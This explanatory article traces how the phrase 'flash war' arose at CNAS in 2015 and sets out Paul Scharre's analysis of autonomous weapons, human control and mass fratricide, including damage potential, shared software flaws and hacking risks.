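# "Flash War": How the Idea Arose in Studies of Autonomous Weapons Risk

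## What does "flash war" mean, and what debate did it enter?

A flash war is a conflict that interacting automated or autonomous weapons start or escalate faster than people can intervene. "Autonomous" here means that once someone switches a weapon on, it selects and attacks particular targets that no person has chosen. The name echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The danger is hypothetical. The phrase appeared when fully autonomous weapons hardly existed, and described what might happen if rival armed forces came to rely on them.

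Writers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the phrase "flash war" into print in April 2015. The following February, CNAS fellow Paul Scharre provided the theory of accidents behind it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). He argued that competing armed forces will each want to act faster, that speed requires more automation, and that more automation speeds up the battle further. Unexpected interactions between the systems, or hacking, could then start a war in which "conflicts quickly spiral out of human control".

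### Two claims under one name

Discussions of flash war tend to run together two claims that need different evidence.

One risk is that a weapon goes wrong and keeps attacking the wrong targets. In Scharre's extreme case, it fires until it runs out of ammunition. Weapons of the same type run the same software, so a single flaw could affect many of them at once, and they might turn on their own side. He calls this mass fratricide, and it could happen to an army even if its opponent had no automation.

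The other claim is that systems on two or more sides could react to each other and widen a conflict before anyone has decided to widen it. This can happen even when every weapon works as its designers intended. The problem comes from how the systems behave together, which no side could test beforehand because the sides don't show each other their software.

Strictly, only the second claim describes a flash war. An air-defense battery that shoots down friendly aircraft has caused a disaster but has not started a war. Still, a single incident can involve both. Scharre imagines a fully autonomous drone patrolling a disputed area during a crisis. It finds a legitimate enemy target and fires when its commanders do not want to fight. One side's machine has misjudged the situation, and what follows depends on how the other side or its machines respond.

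Most of his report is about how a single armed force can lose control of its own weapons. The sentence about flash war comes in the conclusion, beside a remark that strategic stability deserves further study. A reader can therefore accept the argument about malfunctioning weapons and still doubt that machines could start a war between two countries.

### Three kinds of human control

Both claims turn on how soon a person can stop the machine, and the literature sorts weapons accordingly.

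In semi-autonomous operation, usually called having a "human in the loop", the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. For example, a computer may find a software update but install it only when its owner clicks to agree. Scharre also classes the HARM, an American missile that homes in on the emissions of enemy radars, as semi-autonomous, although the crew need do nothing more after launch. The missile flies for only about four and a half minutes and its seeker has a limited field of view, so it is of little use unless the crew fires it at a radar they already know or suspect to be there. A person therefore picks the target, and the automation helps the missile hit it.

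In supervised autonomous operation, or "human on the loop", the machine keeps operating unless a person stops it. A self-driving car works this way when a person sits ready to steer or brake. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard defense against aircraft and missiles, has such a mode. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had supervised defensive systems in use or in development. These systems exist because a barrage of missiles or rockets can arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Armed forces had so far used them only to defend bases and vehicles with people in them, against objects rather than people, and with operators close enough to intervene at the hardware level if the software failed.

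In fully autonomous operation, with the "human out of the loop", nobody can watch the machine and step in while it works. A household thermostat runs this way when the family is away, and they learn whether it did what they wanted only when they return. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours looking for radars, then dives into one it finds. The people who launch it know roughly where radars may be, but not which one it will destroy. In early 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find no other operational weapon of its type.

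These labels describe the relationship between a person and a machine, not how clever or dangerous the machine is. Scharre and Michael Horowitz compare a land mine with a toaster. Each works by a simple mechanical switch and neither waits for human approval once set, but the consequences of an error are very different. A supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a primer for diplomats by Scharre, Horowitz and Kelley Sayler, defines it as an autonomous weapon whose operators can monitor and stop it.

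In practice, the borders between categories of human control are less firm than the definitions suggest. Scharre offers the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, as a model of how to keep a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, cites a US Army publication that supports this view, but then quotes the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, who says the operator has only a veto and about half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch concluded that when supervision is so limited that it hardly counts, a weapon should be classed as fully autonomous, whatever its official category. That position is persuasive for anyone worried about a flash war, because an operator who has the authority to intervene but not the time cannot slow an exchange between machines.

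### What the Pentagon had already written

The US Defense Department had a term for the basic failure, "unintended engagement", before anyone at CNAS wrote of flash wars. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dated 21 November 2012, defines this as a use of force that damages people or things that "human operators did not intend to be the targets" of American military action. The definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. In January 2023 the department replaced the directive with a revised version under the same title and number.

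Although much of the public argument that followed was legal, the 2012 directive was in large part a safety document. Its declared purpose was to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, list some of what it demanded:

- safeties in both hardware and software
- tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts
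- clear procedures for switching functions on and off
- limits on how long a system may operate
- protection against tampering and cyberattack
- training for the people who use the weapon

The definition suits the claim about malfunctioning weapons better than the claim about interacting ones. A missile hitting a friendly aircraft is an unintended engagement, and so is a drone attacking an enemy ship that its commanders meant to leave alone. But if two automated forces trade fire and every shot hits something its own side's rules allowed it to hit, each engagement might count as intended, and the resulting war might still be one that neither government wanted.

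### The argument over law and ethics, 2012 to 2015

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, appeared two days before the directive. The two organizations asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding treaty. They noted that some experts expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years, and they wanted the prohibition in place first.

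Their legal case rested on the rules that an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Human Rights Watch argued that these judgments often depend on reading human intentions. A soldier may be able to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, but it believed a robot could not. It also argued that because robots feel no compassion, a dictator could use them against a population that human troops would refuse to attack. If a robot killed unlawfully, it added, it would be hard to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible, and pointless to punish the robot.

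The report did warn that war would become more likely, but for a political reason. Leaders would find it easier to choose force if their own troops faced no danger. The distinguishing feature of a flash war, by contrast, is that no leader makes that choice.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, took up the call for a ban and had 54 member groups by early 2015. Opponents included the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argued that a ban would not work and that the existing laws of war could govern these weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a ban was premature because robots might reduce civilian casualties. The bibliography compiled by CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project* shows that much of the writing of these years debated whether such weapons were legal or moral and whether to ban them.

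Diplomats discussed the subject under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a few determined states can hold up a new rule. According to Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, the CCW meeting of May 2014 was the first multilateral discussion of lethal autonomous weapons. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) records that Scharre explained the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop to delegates at a second meeting of experts in April 2015. Both meetings were informal, and no treaty text was under negotiation. *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems*, from the Stockholm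 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that only a handful of states favored a pre-emptive ban, while most were still trying to understand what autonomy in weapons would mean. In 2016 the members agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject.

Much of the discussion in Geneva was about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organization Article 36 had introduced in 2013. Some people took it as a guide to obeying existing law. Others wanted a new legal requirement that would forbid any weapon lacking such control, even one that could satisfy every other rule. It was hard to say how much control is meaningful. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigned for limits, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that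 this standard would rule out the catapult, whose crew often could not see where the stone would land and could never call it back. They also rejected the opposite extreme, in which a person presses a firing button whenever a light comes on, because that person acts without any of the information needed to make a decision.

### The Ethical Autonomy Project

CNAS entered this debate in October 2014 with its Ethical Autonomy Project, directed by Scharre, Horowitz and Ben FitzGerald. Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and FitzGerald ran CNAS's technology program. CNAS (2014) promised reports, public events and a clearinghouse for research from all sides, and listed strategic stability among the project's subjects, along with law, morality, ethics and policy. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation funded the project.

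The project was privately funded but had close ties to the Pentagon. Waxman (2014), in *New CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons*, advised readers to follow it for that reason and noted that Scharre had led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. This background makes Scharre a well-informed source on how the department thought about failure. It also helps to explain why he brought the directive's concern with unintended engagements into a debate that others framed in terms of rights and accountability.

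The project's second paper shows the subject changing. In it, Horowitz and Scharre found three worries behind the demand for meaningful human control: that nobody would be accountable for a weapon's errors, that people would cease to be morally responsible for killing, and that the weapon might be uncontrollable. On the third worry, they described a weapon that is legal when it works properly but does great harm when it malfunctions or meets an unforeseen situation. They observed that militaries generally do not want weapons they cannot control, but that one that feared falling behind a rival might accept the risk.

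The 2016 report examined that possibility. Scharre asked what makes human control effective, setting aside the legal and moral question of what makes it meaningful. He assumed that the weapon performs its basic functions and complies with the laws of war under most conditions. He acknowledged that this assumption was debatable, but thought it already held in a few settings, such as attacks on military vehicles where no civilians are present, or undersea combat. He then compared an autonomous weapon with a semi-autonomous one doing the same job, to see what removing the person would add to the danger.

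John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research had also treated safety as a separate problem in an October 2014 talk on catastrophic accidents and meaningful human control. Scharre's report cites the talk as a related analysis. Separating safety from the legal case for a ban had a practical advantage, because commanders who rejected that case entirely would still have reason to care whether their weapons might fire on their own troops.

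Human Rights Watch would have rejected Scharre's starting assumption, because it held that no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. In an argument about safety, though, the assumption is a concession to the weapons' defenders. If the weapons were worse at telling targets apart than Scharre supposed, a person would have more attacks on wrong targets to stop.

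## Who used the phrase first?

The earliest known use of "flash war" in this sense is in an April 2015 article by Alexander Velez-Green, a research intern at CNAS. Defense One, an American website on military affairs, published it as diplomats gathered in Geneva for the second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. Within about two days the site ran another CNAS article containing the phrase, by Scharre and Horowitz. The order of publication is fairly certain, but it is much harder to say who thought of the phrase, because the authors were colleagues and an outside campaigner had probably already made the comparison with the stock market to a CNAS audience.

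### Two articles in one week

In *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, written for Defense One, Velez-Green argued that automated systems often produce unexpected results, and that with weapons the result could be a war. In one of his three examples, two booksellers' competing pricing programs pushed the price of a textbook above $23 million on Amazon. Another was the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when Oko, a new Soviet early-warning system, indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. He kept the alert from his superiors, although he was required to report it. The third example was the flash crash, in which, he said, the trading programs in effect determined their own actions.

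Velez-Green noted that Petrov had the chance to stop a machine's mistake from going further, while nobody on Wall Street had time to do the same. He argued that autonomous weapons could remove people from decisions about escalation, and that a single engagement might then grow very quickly, especially if several weapons reacted to each other in a feedback loop. Using the Geneva abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems, he concluded, "Instead of a flash crash, LAWS could start a 'flash war.'" A few paragraphs later he used the phrase again, without quotation marks, for an imagined exchange of automatic cyberattacks between two countries.

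Some of his examples fit the phrase better than others. In Petrov's case, one machine gave a false alarm and no rival machine reacted to it, so the story is better evidence for keeping a person in the loop than for the danger of machines interacting. The pricing and trading programs are a closer fit, because their interaction caused the trouble.

Velez-Green thought autonomous weapons also had "great potential to promote strategic stability", and he did not ask for a ban. He ended by asking the armed forces developing them how a given weapon might malfunction, whether other autonomous weapons, friendly, neutral or hostile, would be operating in the same place, and what risks that would create. He also asked whether it was worth keeping a person in the loop, if only as a "human circuit breaker" to control escalation.

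Scharre and Horowitz covered more topics in *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, also for Defense One. They discussed why governments might want autonomous weapons, how the weapons might fail, and how they would affect the military profession. "Flash war" appears once, in the passage on failure. They attributed failures to programming errors, operators using a system incorrectly, and unpredictable surroundings. They wrote that unpredictable surroundings were a particular problem when several autonomous systems interact at high speed.

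They then warned that a malfunction or a hacker might cause "mass fratricide". A software "kill switch" would help only if the communications link still worked and the weapon still responded to commands. If many autonomous systems malfunctioned, events could run out of control, as the market had in 2010. The worst results would be the deaths of friendly troops or civilians, or unintended escalation in a crisis, "potentially even a 'flash war'".

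Scharre and Horowitz used the phrase only in passing in that article and gave far more space to responsibility. They suggested that whoever launched an autonomous weapon would be like a passenger in a car without a steering wheel, who can decide whether to get in but can't control the ride. Engineers and programmers would in effect be selecting the targets, which soldiers had always done.

Defense One's author page for Velez-Green lists *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, and its page for Horowitz lists *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* as by Scharre and Horowitz.

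The sources give two dates for each article. A reposted copy of the article by Velez-Green (2015) is dated 12 April, the Sunday before the Geneva meeting opened, but CNAS's listing of *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) is dated 14 April. For the joint article, Horowitz (2024) gives 14 April in his curriculum vitae, but CNAS's listing of *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) is dated 15 April. CNAS probably posted each notice a day or two after Defense One published the article. Velez-Green's article comes first whether one compares the two CNAS listings or compares the repost with Horowitz's curriculum vitae. The articles share a date only if one compares CNAS's listing for Velez-Green with Horowitz's curriculum vitae.

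However, a lead of a day or two is poor evidence of who had the idea first. Both articles open by saying what delegates "will" discuss that week, and the meeting ran from 13 to 17 April, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Both pieces were probably finished before it began, so the order of publication may reflect only an editor's schedule.

### How the meaning shifted

Velez-Green and his senior colleagues used the phrase in slightly different senses. For Velez-Green, a flash war grows out of interaction between weapons, even if none of them malfunctions. Just before using the phrase, he explains how a single engagement could escalate without anyone deciding to escalate it.

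Scharre and Horowitz gave malfunction, cyberattack and unforeseen surroundings as the triggers. They had mentioned interaction between systems earlier in the article, but the sentence that leads to "flash war" is about "a host of autonomous systems malfunctioning" and does not mention an opponent's machines. They did not define the phrase, except to present it as an extreme form of unintended escalation. A reader could take them to mean that one side's faulty weapons attack the wrong targets and the other side, perhaps after some thought, treats the attack as an act of war. Such a war would be accidental, but it would not have to be fast or involve automation on both sides.

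By February 2016 Scharre had moved closer to the intern's version. The conclusion of *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* gives the triggers as "unexpected interactions between autonomous systems or hacking". Scharre no longer lists ordinary malfunction, although much of the report is about it. A few sentences earlier, he calls for a common set of international expectations because autonomous systems might interact dangerously, so he seems to mean systems belonging to different countries. He also adds the brief gloss about conflicts escaping human control, which the joint article lacked.

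The difference determines whether mass fratricide could count as a flash war. Under Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 wording, it might if it worsened a crisis. It would not under Velez-Green's usage, which requires weapons to react to one another. Scharre's 2016 sentence falls between the two, because he allows hacking as a separate cause but does not say whether a hacked weapon must then meet an automated response.

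In all three texts the phrase first appears in quotation marks. The authors may have borrowed it, or they may only have expected readers to find it unfamiliar. Scharre and Horowitz also put quotation marks around "flash crash", an established term, and "human circuit breakers", so the punctuation is weak evidence either way.

### The idea before the name

Scharre was writing about escalation well before anyone at CNAS called it "flash war". In July 2014, Scharre's two-part post for the legal website Just Security, *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, listed "fratricide, civilian casualties, and inadvertent escalation" as risks from "autonomous systems gone awry". The joint article of April 2015 and the summary of the 2016 report list the same three outcomes in the same order, with only small changes of wording. Scharre and Horowitz added "flash war" to the end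 of the list in the April 2015 article.

The second part of the 2014 post, where the list appears, does not draw a comparison with the stock market or describe rival machines reacting to each other. Scharre did note that a more complex machine might interact with its environment in ways its operators did not expect. But he was not convinced that armed forces were moving toward weapons with no person in the loop, and he gave examples of the opposite. In the 1990s the US Navy had retired the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. Officers told him that nobody had ever properly understood how to use it. A ship's crew had to know roughly where the enemy was to know where to fire. He added that the newest version of the Israeli Harpy lets a person choose the target.

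Scharre's explanation was that a commander who stays in contact with a weapon is less likely to waste an expensive munition or hit friendly troops. He expected the difficult choices to arise where an enemy jammed the communications link. If most armed forces have good reasons to keep people in the loop, machines will rarely fight each other unsupervised, so the flash war argument depends on the competitive pressure toward speed that he described in 2016.

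John Borrie's UN talk of October 2014 is a different kind of precursor. Scharre cites the talk and thanks Borrie for comments on the 2016 report, which helps explain where the report's accident theory came from. This doesn't connect Borrie with the phrase "flash war", and an accident in one complex system is a different problem from escalation between two systems.

The physicist Mark Gubrud came nearer to the complete idea by combining the two main elements of the later argument, the interaction between rival systems and the comparison with the stock market. In a 2015 post for The New Atlantis, part of a series on that year's Geneva meeting, he recalled a "recent" CNAS roundtable hosted by Scharre. There he had stressed the danger of armed autonomous systems from different nations interacting, and had compared it to trading programs that operate too fast for people to control, citing the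 flash crash, which he misdated to March 2010.

The roundtable at CNAS's offices probably took place before either article appeared. Gubrud was in Geneva on 13 April, delivering the opening statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2015). Scharre spoke there the same day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015). Both would have had difficulty attending a roundtable at CNAS that week.

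Gubrud's account is his own recollection, and Velez-Green may not have been in the room. Even so, the account weakens any claim that the idea began with the two articles. It also shows that the comparison appealed to people who disagreed about the remedy. Gubrud was speaking in Geneva for a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whereas Scharre and Horowitz recommended combining human and machine decision-making.

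Four months later, in August 2015, the futurist Jamais Cascio also made the comparison with high-frequency trading, but he called the problem "high-frequency" military AI. He was writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about an open letter against autonomous weapons, which he had signed. He worried that if an opponent's software decides within moments, it would become inefficient or even dangerous for leaders to stop and think about the consequences. Military software might also sacrifice a long-term position for a quick advantage, for reasons nobody could reconstruct afterward, and opponents would learn to trick it into bad decisions.

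Cascio differed from the CNAS writers on the value of keeping a person in the loop. He thought fully autonomous weapons were somewhat less likely than some people feared, and worried more about semi-autonomous ones that give their operators an "illusion of control". If software picks the bombing targets and a person only taps a button, he argued, the person takes the blame for a decision the code has in effect made. This is a serious problem for the "human circuit breaker" that both Defense One articles recommended. Cascio wrote after those articles, so his piece is not evidence that he reached the comparison independently, though it does show that "flash war" had not become the only name for the problem.

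### A phrase among colleagues

Velez-Green could easily have introduced the phrase to his senior colleagues or picked it up from them. The biography in the repost of his piece describes him as an intern in CNAS's 20YY Warfare Initiative who studied how autonomous weapons affect strategic stability. Scharre directed that initiative. Horowitz lists a later working paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability that he wrote with Scharre and Velez-Green.

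Both Defense One articles use the flash crash as a warning, point to the circuit breakers that regulators adopted afterward, and call for "human circuit breakers" in weapons. Two authors might each come up with "flash war" independently, but they are less likely to also come up with the same name for the solution. More likely, the group had been discussing the comparison before the Geneva meeting, and each author drew on those discussions.

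Scharre and Horowitz credited nobody with the phrase. Scharre gave no source for it in 2016 either, and his acknowledgments do not mention Velez-Green. The lack of credit is consistent with the phrase being in common use in the office, though opinion articles rarely carry citations and few writers footnote a two-word expression.

Velez-Green's is therefore the first known use of the phrase in print, by a narrow margin. The same evidence does not establish that either he or Scharre, who did the most to develop the argument, coined it. "Flash crash" had been in use for five years, and adapting it to weapons required changing only one word. Someone else may well have done so earlier, in a talk or an obscure post that nobody has yet connected with the CNAS articles.

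## How could one fault become mass fratricide?

Scharre and Horowitz warned of mass fratricide in April 2015 but did not work out how it would unfold. Scharre did so in his 2016 report. He began by explaining that to control an unsupervised machine, operators need to predict how it will behave where they use it, including when it will fail, and need a way to correct it when it does. He counted any behavior the operators did not intend as a failure, so a weapon can fail even when every part works and the software runs exactly as written.

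He treated risk as a combination of the probability of such a failure and its consequences. He wrote at length about why failures happen, but he compared weapons only by the consequences of failure.

### Damage potential

Scharre measured consequences by "damage potential", the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it or it stops. For a weapon, this depends on five things:

- inherent hazard, or how much harm the task can do if it goes wrong
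- the time between the failure and its correction
- the speed at which the weapon engages targets
- magazine depth, meaning all the ammunition it carries
- geographic reach

Inherent hazard varies with the weapon, its targets and its surroundings. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. The other factors largely determine how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake. If both were fully autonomous, an intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more damage than a small quadcopter with a pistol.

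Whether a person can stop a malfunctioning system depends on both how fast it moves and how quickly the person reacts. An attentive person with a brake and steering wheel can stop a slow self-driving car before it hits a crowd, but a distracted passenger with the same controls has little chance of preventing a crash at highway speed in dense traffic.

Scharre argued for keeping a human in the loop to approve attacks mainly because this can limit how many wrong attacks follow the first. He did not claim that it prevents every wrong attack. The operator may learn of a fault only after it has done some harm, but can then refuse the next attack.

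A weapon can also cause trouble without firing. In a footnote, Scharre credits John Borrie with the example of an armed machine that stops obeying commands, like a "mad guard dog". Its own side would have to keep clear of it, as it would of a minefield laid by accident, and a mobile weapon could close off a much larger area than mines.

For an armed force as a whole, the relevant figure is aggregate damage potential, the harm that all weapons of one type in use at the same time could do if they began to fail. Scharre counted these weapons together because they share software.

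### Four weapons with the same error

Scharre applied these ideas to four weapons that attack enemy radars: two real ones, the HARM and the Harpy, and two hypothetical drones that could fire several missiles and return to base. Only one of the drones would need a remote controller's approval for each target. He supposed that all four weapons use the same seeker and targeting software, and that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

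| Weapon | Opportunity to find a wrong target | Wrong strikes by one weapon | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About four and a half minutes, narrow field of view | One at most | Fire no more of them |
| Harpy loitering munition | More than two and a half hours, wide area | One at most | Launch no more, though those in the air may be beyond recall |
| Drone that needs approval | Wide area | Only those a controller approves | Refuse the next request |
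| Drone that needs no approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, over thousands of miles | As many as it has missiles | Nothing until it returns or runs out |

The error is least dangerous in a HARM, because a friendly radar or civilian object would have to be in front of the seeker during the short time it is active. A Harpy stays in the air more than 30 times as long and searches a much wider area, so it is more likely to find something it should not attack. Each Harpy can still destroy only one object, but the danger grows if a unit has launched many of them before anyone discovers the flaw, because the operators may be unable to call them back.

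The drone that needs approval would search as widely as a Harpy, but it would send its controller the target's location, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings. After approval, it would fire a missile much like a HARM at that one target. If the missile went astray, the controller could correct for the problem or refuse all later requests. Without a controller, the drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

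A HARM's crew choose its target, so they can consider whether that radar is in a city or near civilians. Anyone launching a Harpy or the fully autonomous drone can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable.

Mass fratricide requires a weapon that can fire repeatedly, or many weapons in use at once, so autonomy alone is not enough. The Harpy is autonomous, yet a single faulty Harpy can hit no more wrong targets than a single faulty HARM. When Scharre called higher damage potential "intrinsic" to autonomous weapons, he was comparing each one with an equivalent weapon that needs human approval, not with every weapon under human control.

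### Fifty drones and one flaw

Suppose an air force is flying fifty drones of the same type, each carrying four missiles and all with the same targeting flaw. If nobody can halt them, they could make up to 50 × 4 = 200 wrong strikes.

If humans must approve each strike, the number of wrong strikes depends on how soon the controllers notice the mistake. Suppose each drone comes across one false target an hour, so that the fleet finds one about every 72 seconds, and the controllers trust the software and approve every request until they notice the mistake and warn one another. If that took ten minutes, they would approve about eight wrong strikes. If it took an hour, they would approve 50. Without anyone to stop them, the drones would fire all 200 missiles in four hours, well within the endurance that Scharre imagined.

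Each drone can strike false targets until it runs out of missiles or someone halts the attacks. The number of wrong strikes is therefore roughly N × min(m, r × t), where N is the number of drones, m the missiles on each, r the false targets each drone finds per hour, and t the hours until the halt. Human approval reduces the total only by shortening t.

The figure of 200 is a maximum, reached only if every drone meets at least four objects that trigger the flaw. A flaw that appears only in rare conditions might affect a few drones or none. The figure of eight depends on the controllers eventually questioning the software. If they approve whatever it recommends, as a US Patriot crew did before shooting down a British aircraft in 2003, the total could approach 200.

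### Do people fail less alike than software?

Scharre thought the main protection against mass failure was that people differ. He conceded that one person's mistake may kill many, but thousands of people across a battlefield are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Copies of a program lack this variety, so they can all fail in the same way.

Scharre gave a good example of machines failing together when their software met the same unusual condition. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Nobody fired a weapon, but the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Although Air Force engineers knew about the date line, testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Scharre took the story from a retired Air Force general's remarks on CNN.

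Human error is less varied than his argument suggests. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American Super Hornets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification partly to a lack of joint training and cohesion across the whole group of ships, so other crews in the group could have had the same weaknesses.

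One Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot may have shot down three American F-15E jets by mistake over Kuwait in early March 2026. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays this claim from a Wall Street Journal account based on people familiar with the first incident reports. All six American crew members survived. US Central Command had blamed Kuwaiti air defenses and would not say whether a Kuwaiti aircraft was involved, so the pilot's role is less certain than the fact that it was friendly fire. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that Congressional Research Service data list the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

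These cases show that a person in control does not always stop after one wrong shot. However, they involve one ship and one pilot, so they do not contradict Scharre's claim about thousands of people. For people to err on that scale, their errors would need a common source, such as the same doctrine or the same bad data.

Bad data contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, told Congress that because of database shortcomings and procedural errors, officials did not discover that they had the wrong location for the agency or find the right one for the embassy. When everyone who checks a target relies on the same records, another check may add little protection. Differences among people make a mass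 failure less likely, but they protect best when people also have different information and feel free to object.

An armed force could avoid giving every weapon the same software. Security specialists call a population of identical computer systems a monoculture. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier 2010) compares the risk to the Irish potato famine, when a single disease ruined the crop because farmers had planted only one variety. An air force could write different targeting software for different squadrons. It could also put three separately written programs in each drone and allow an attack only if at least two agreed.

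In N-version programming, engineers use several separately written programs for the same task. The benefit depends on the programs making different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together on only one input in 100 million.

In practice the failures are not independent. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined 27 versions of a program, written independently at two universities from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than the researchers had expected. According to Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, each version went through a million automated tests, and the experimenters concluded that they could reject independence at the 99 percent confidence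 level. According to course notes from the University of Washington, separate versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. Varied software should therefore reduce the danger of a shared flaw, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Targeting programs trained on the same images could be especially prone to the same errors.

Variety also costs money. In eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, Schneier says that organizations keep uniform systems because they are cheaper and leave only one thing to support. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but that language models have since made programs much cheaper to produce. An armed force would still have to test and maintain each version, and programs written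 by the same language model might share its mistakes.

Staggering updates is simpler. An air force can install new software on a few drones and wait before installing it on the rest. This should catch a flaw that appears in ordinary use, but it may miss one that, like the F-22s' flaw, appears only in unusual conditions.

Once engineers find a flaw, they can send the same correction to every weapon, which is easier than retraining thousands of people. But they may find it only after a wrong strike, and a drone that has lost contact with its base cannot receive the correction. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and vulnerability to attack are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service. The group wants the US military to certify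 such systems before awarding contracts.

### Hacking and spoofing

An accidental flaw does harm only when the conditions that trigger it happen to arise, but an enemy can create those conditions in many places at once and at the worst moment. Scharre therefore considered hostile action a likely cause of mass fratricide and thought opponents would have strong incentives to try to cause it.

He distinguished hacking, spoofing and "behavioral hacking." Hacking means breaking into a weapon's software, and spoofing means feeding it false data. Behavioral hacking means exploiting a system's predictable responses to make it act against its owner's interest, without breaking in. An enemy who knew what the anti-radar weapons' seeker looks for might make friendly or civilian equipment resemble a hostile radar. Every weapon with the same seeker and software would be open to the same trick.

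As an example of hacking, Scharre cited two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could take remote control of the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars while people were driving them. He also cited experiments by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune on image-recognition networks, which learn to identify objects from large numbers of examples. Shown pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Scharre used the result to show that a machine's mistakes may look nothing like a person's. The result also suggests how an enemy might deceive a fleet, since identical copies of a network would misread the same picture in the same way.

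Scharre argued that people are harder than machines to turn against their own side. Soldiers who hear a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a trick, and if they are given their own base's coordinates as a target, they will assume someone has made an error. A program will carry out such an order unless its designers have anticipated it.

A hack that misdirects a distant drone's missiles might also block the command to stop. Hacking can therefore both cause a failure and delay its correction, which increases the potential damage.

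Giving a weapon no communications link prevents anyone from hacking it remotely, but Scharre pointed out that malicious software can still get in during maintenance. USB drives are notorious for carrying it between military computers. Without a link, the weapon's owners would also be unable to recall it or give it new orders. He thought fear of hacking would be a strange reason to choose full autonomy, which might make a break-in somewhat less likely but much more harmful.

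Human approval is not a complete defense against hacking either. An enemy who controls the data a drone sends back could show its controller a convincing fake of a hostile radar. The controller would need another source of information, such as a second aircraft's view of the target, to recognize the deception.

### Which weapon is safer?

The comparison of the four weapons covers only what happens after each has failed, so it doesn't show which is safest overall. Scharre acknowledged that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. In the invented example of fifty drones, the flaw leads to 200 wrong strikes without human approval and about eight with it. The fleet without human approval would therefore make fewer wrong strikes on average if it failed this way less than about one twenty-fifth as often.

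But an average may be the wrong measure for a commander. Two hundred wrong strikes in one afternoon could lose a battle, while the same number spread over many years might not. This is the best reason to worry about autonomous weapons' aggregate damage potential even if they prove more reliable, and it holds without knowing exactly how often they fail.

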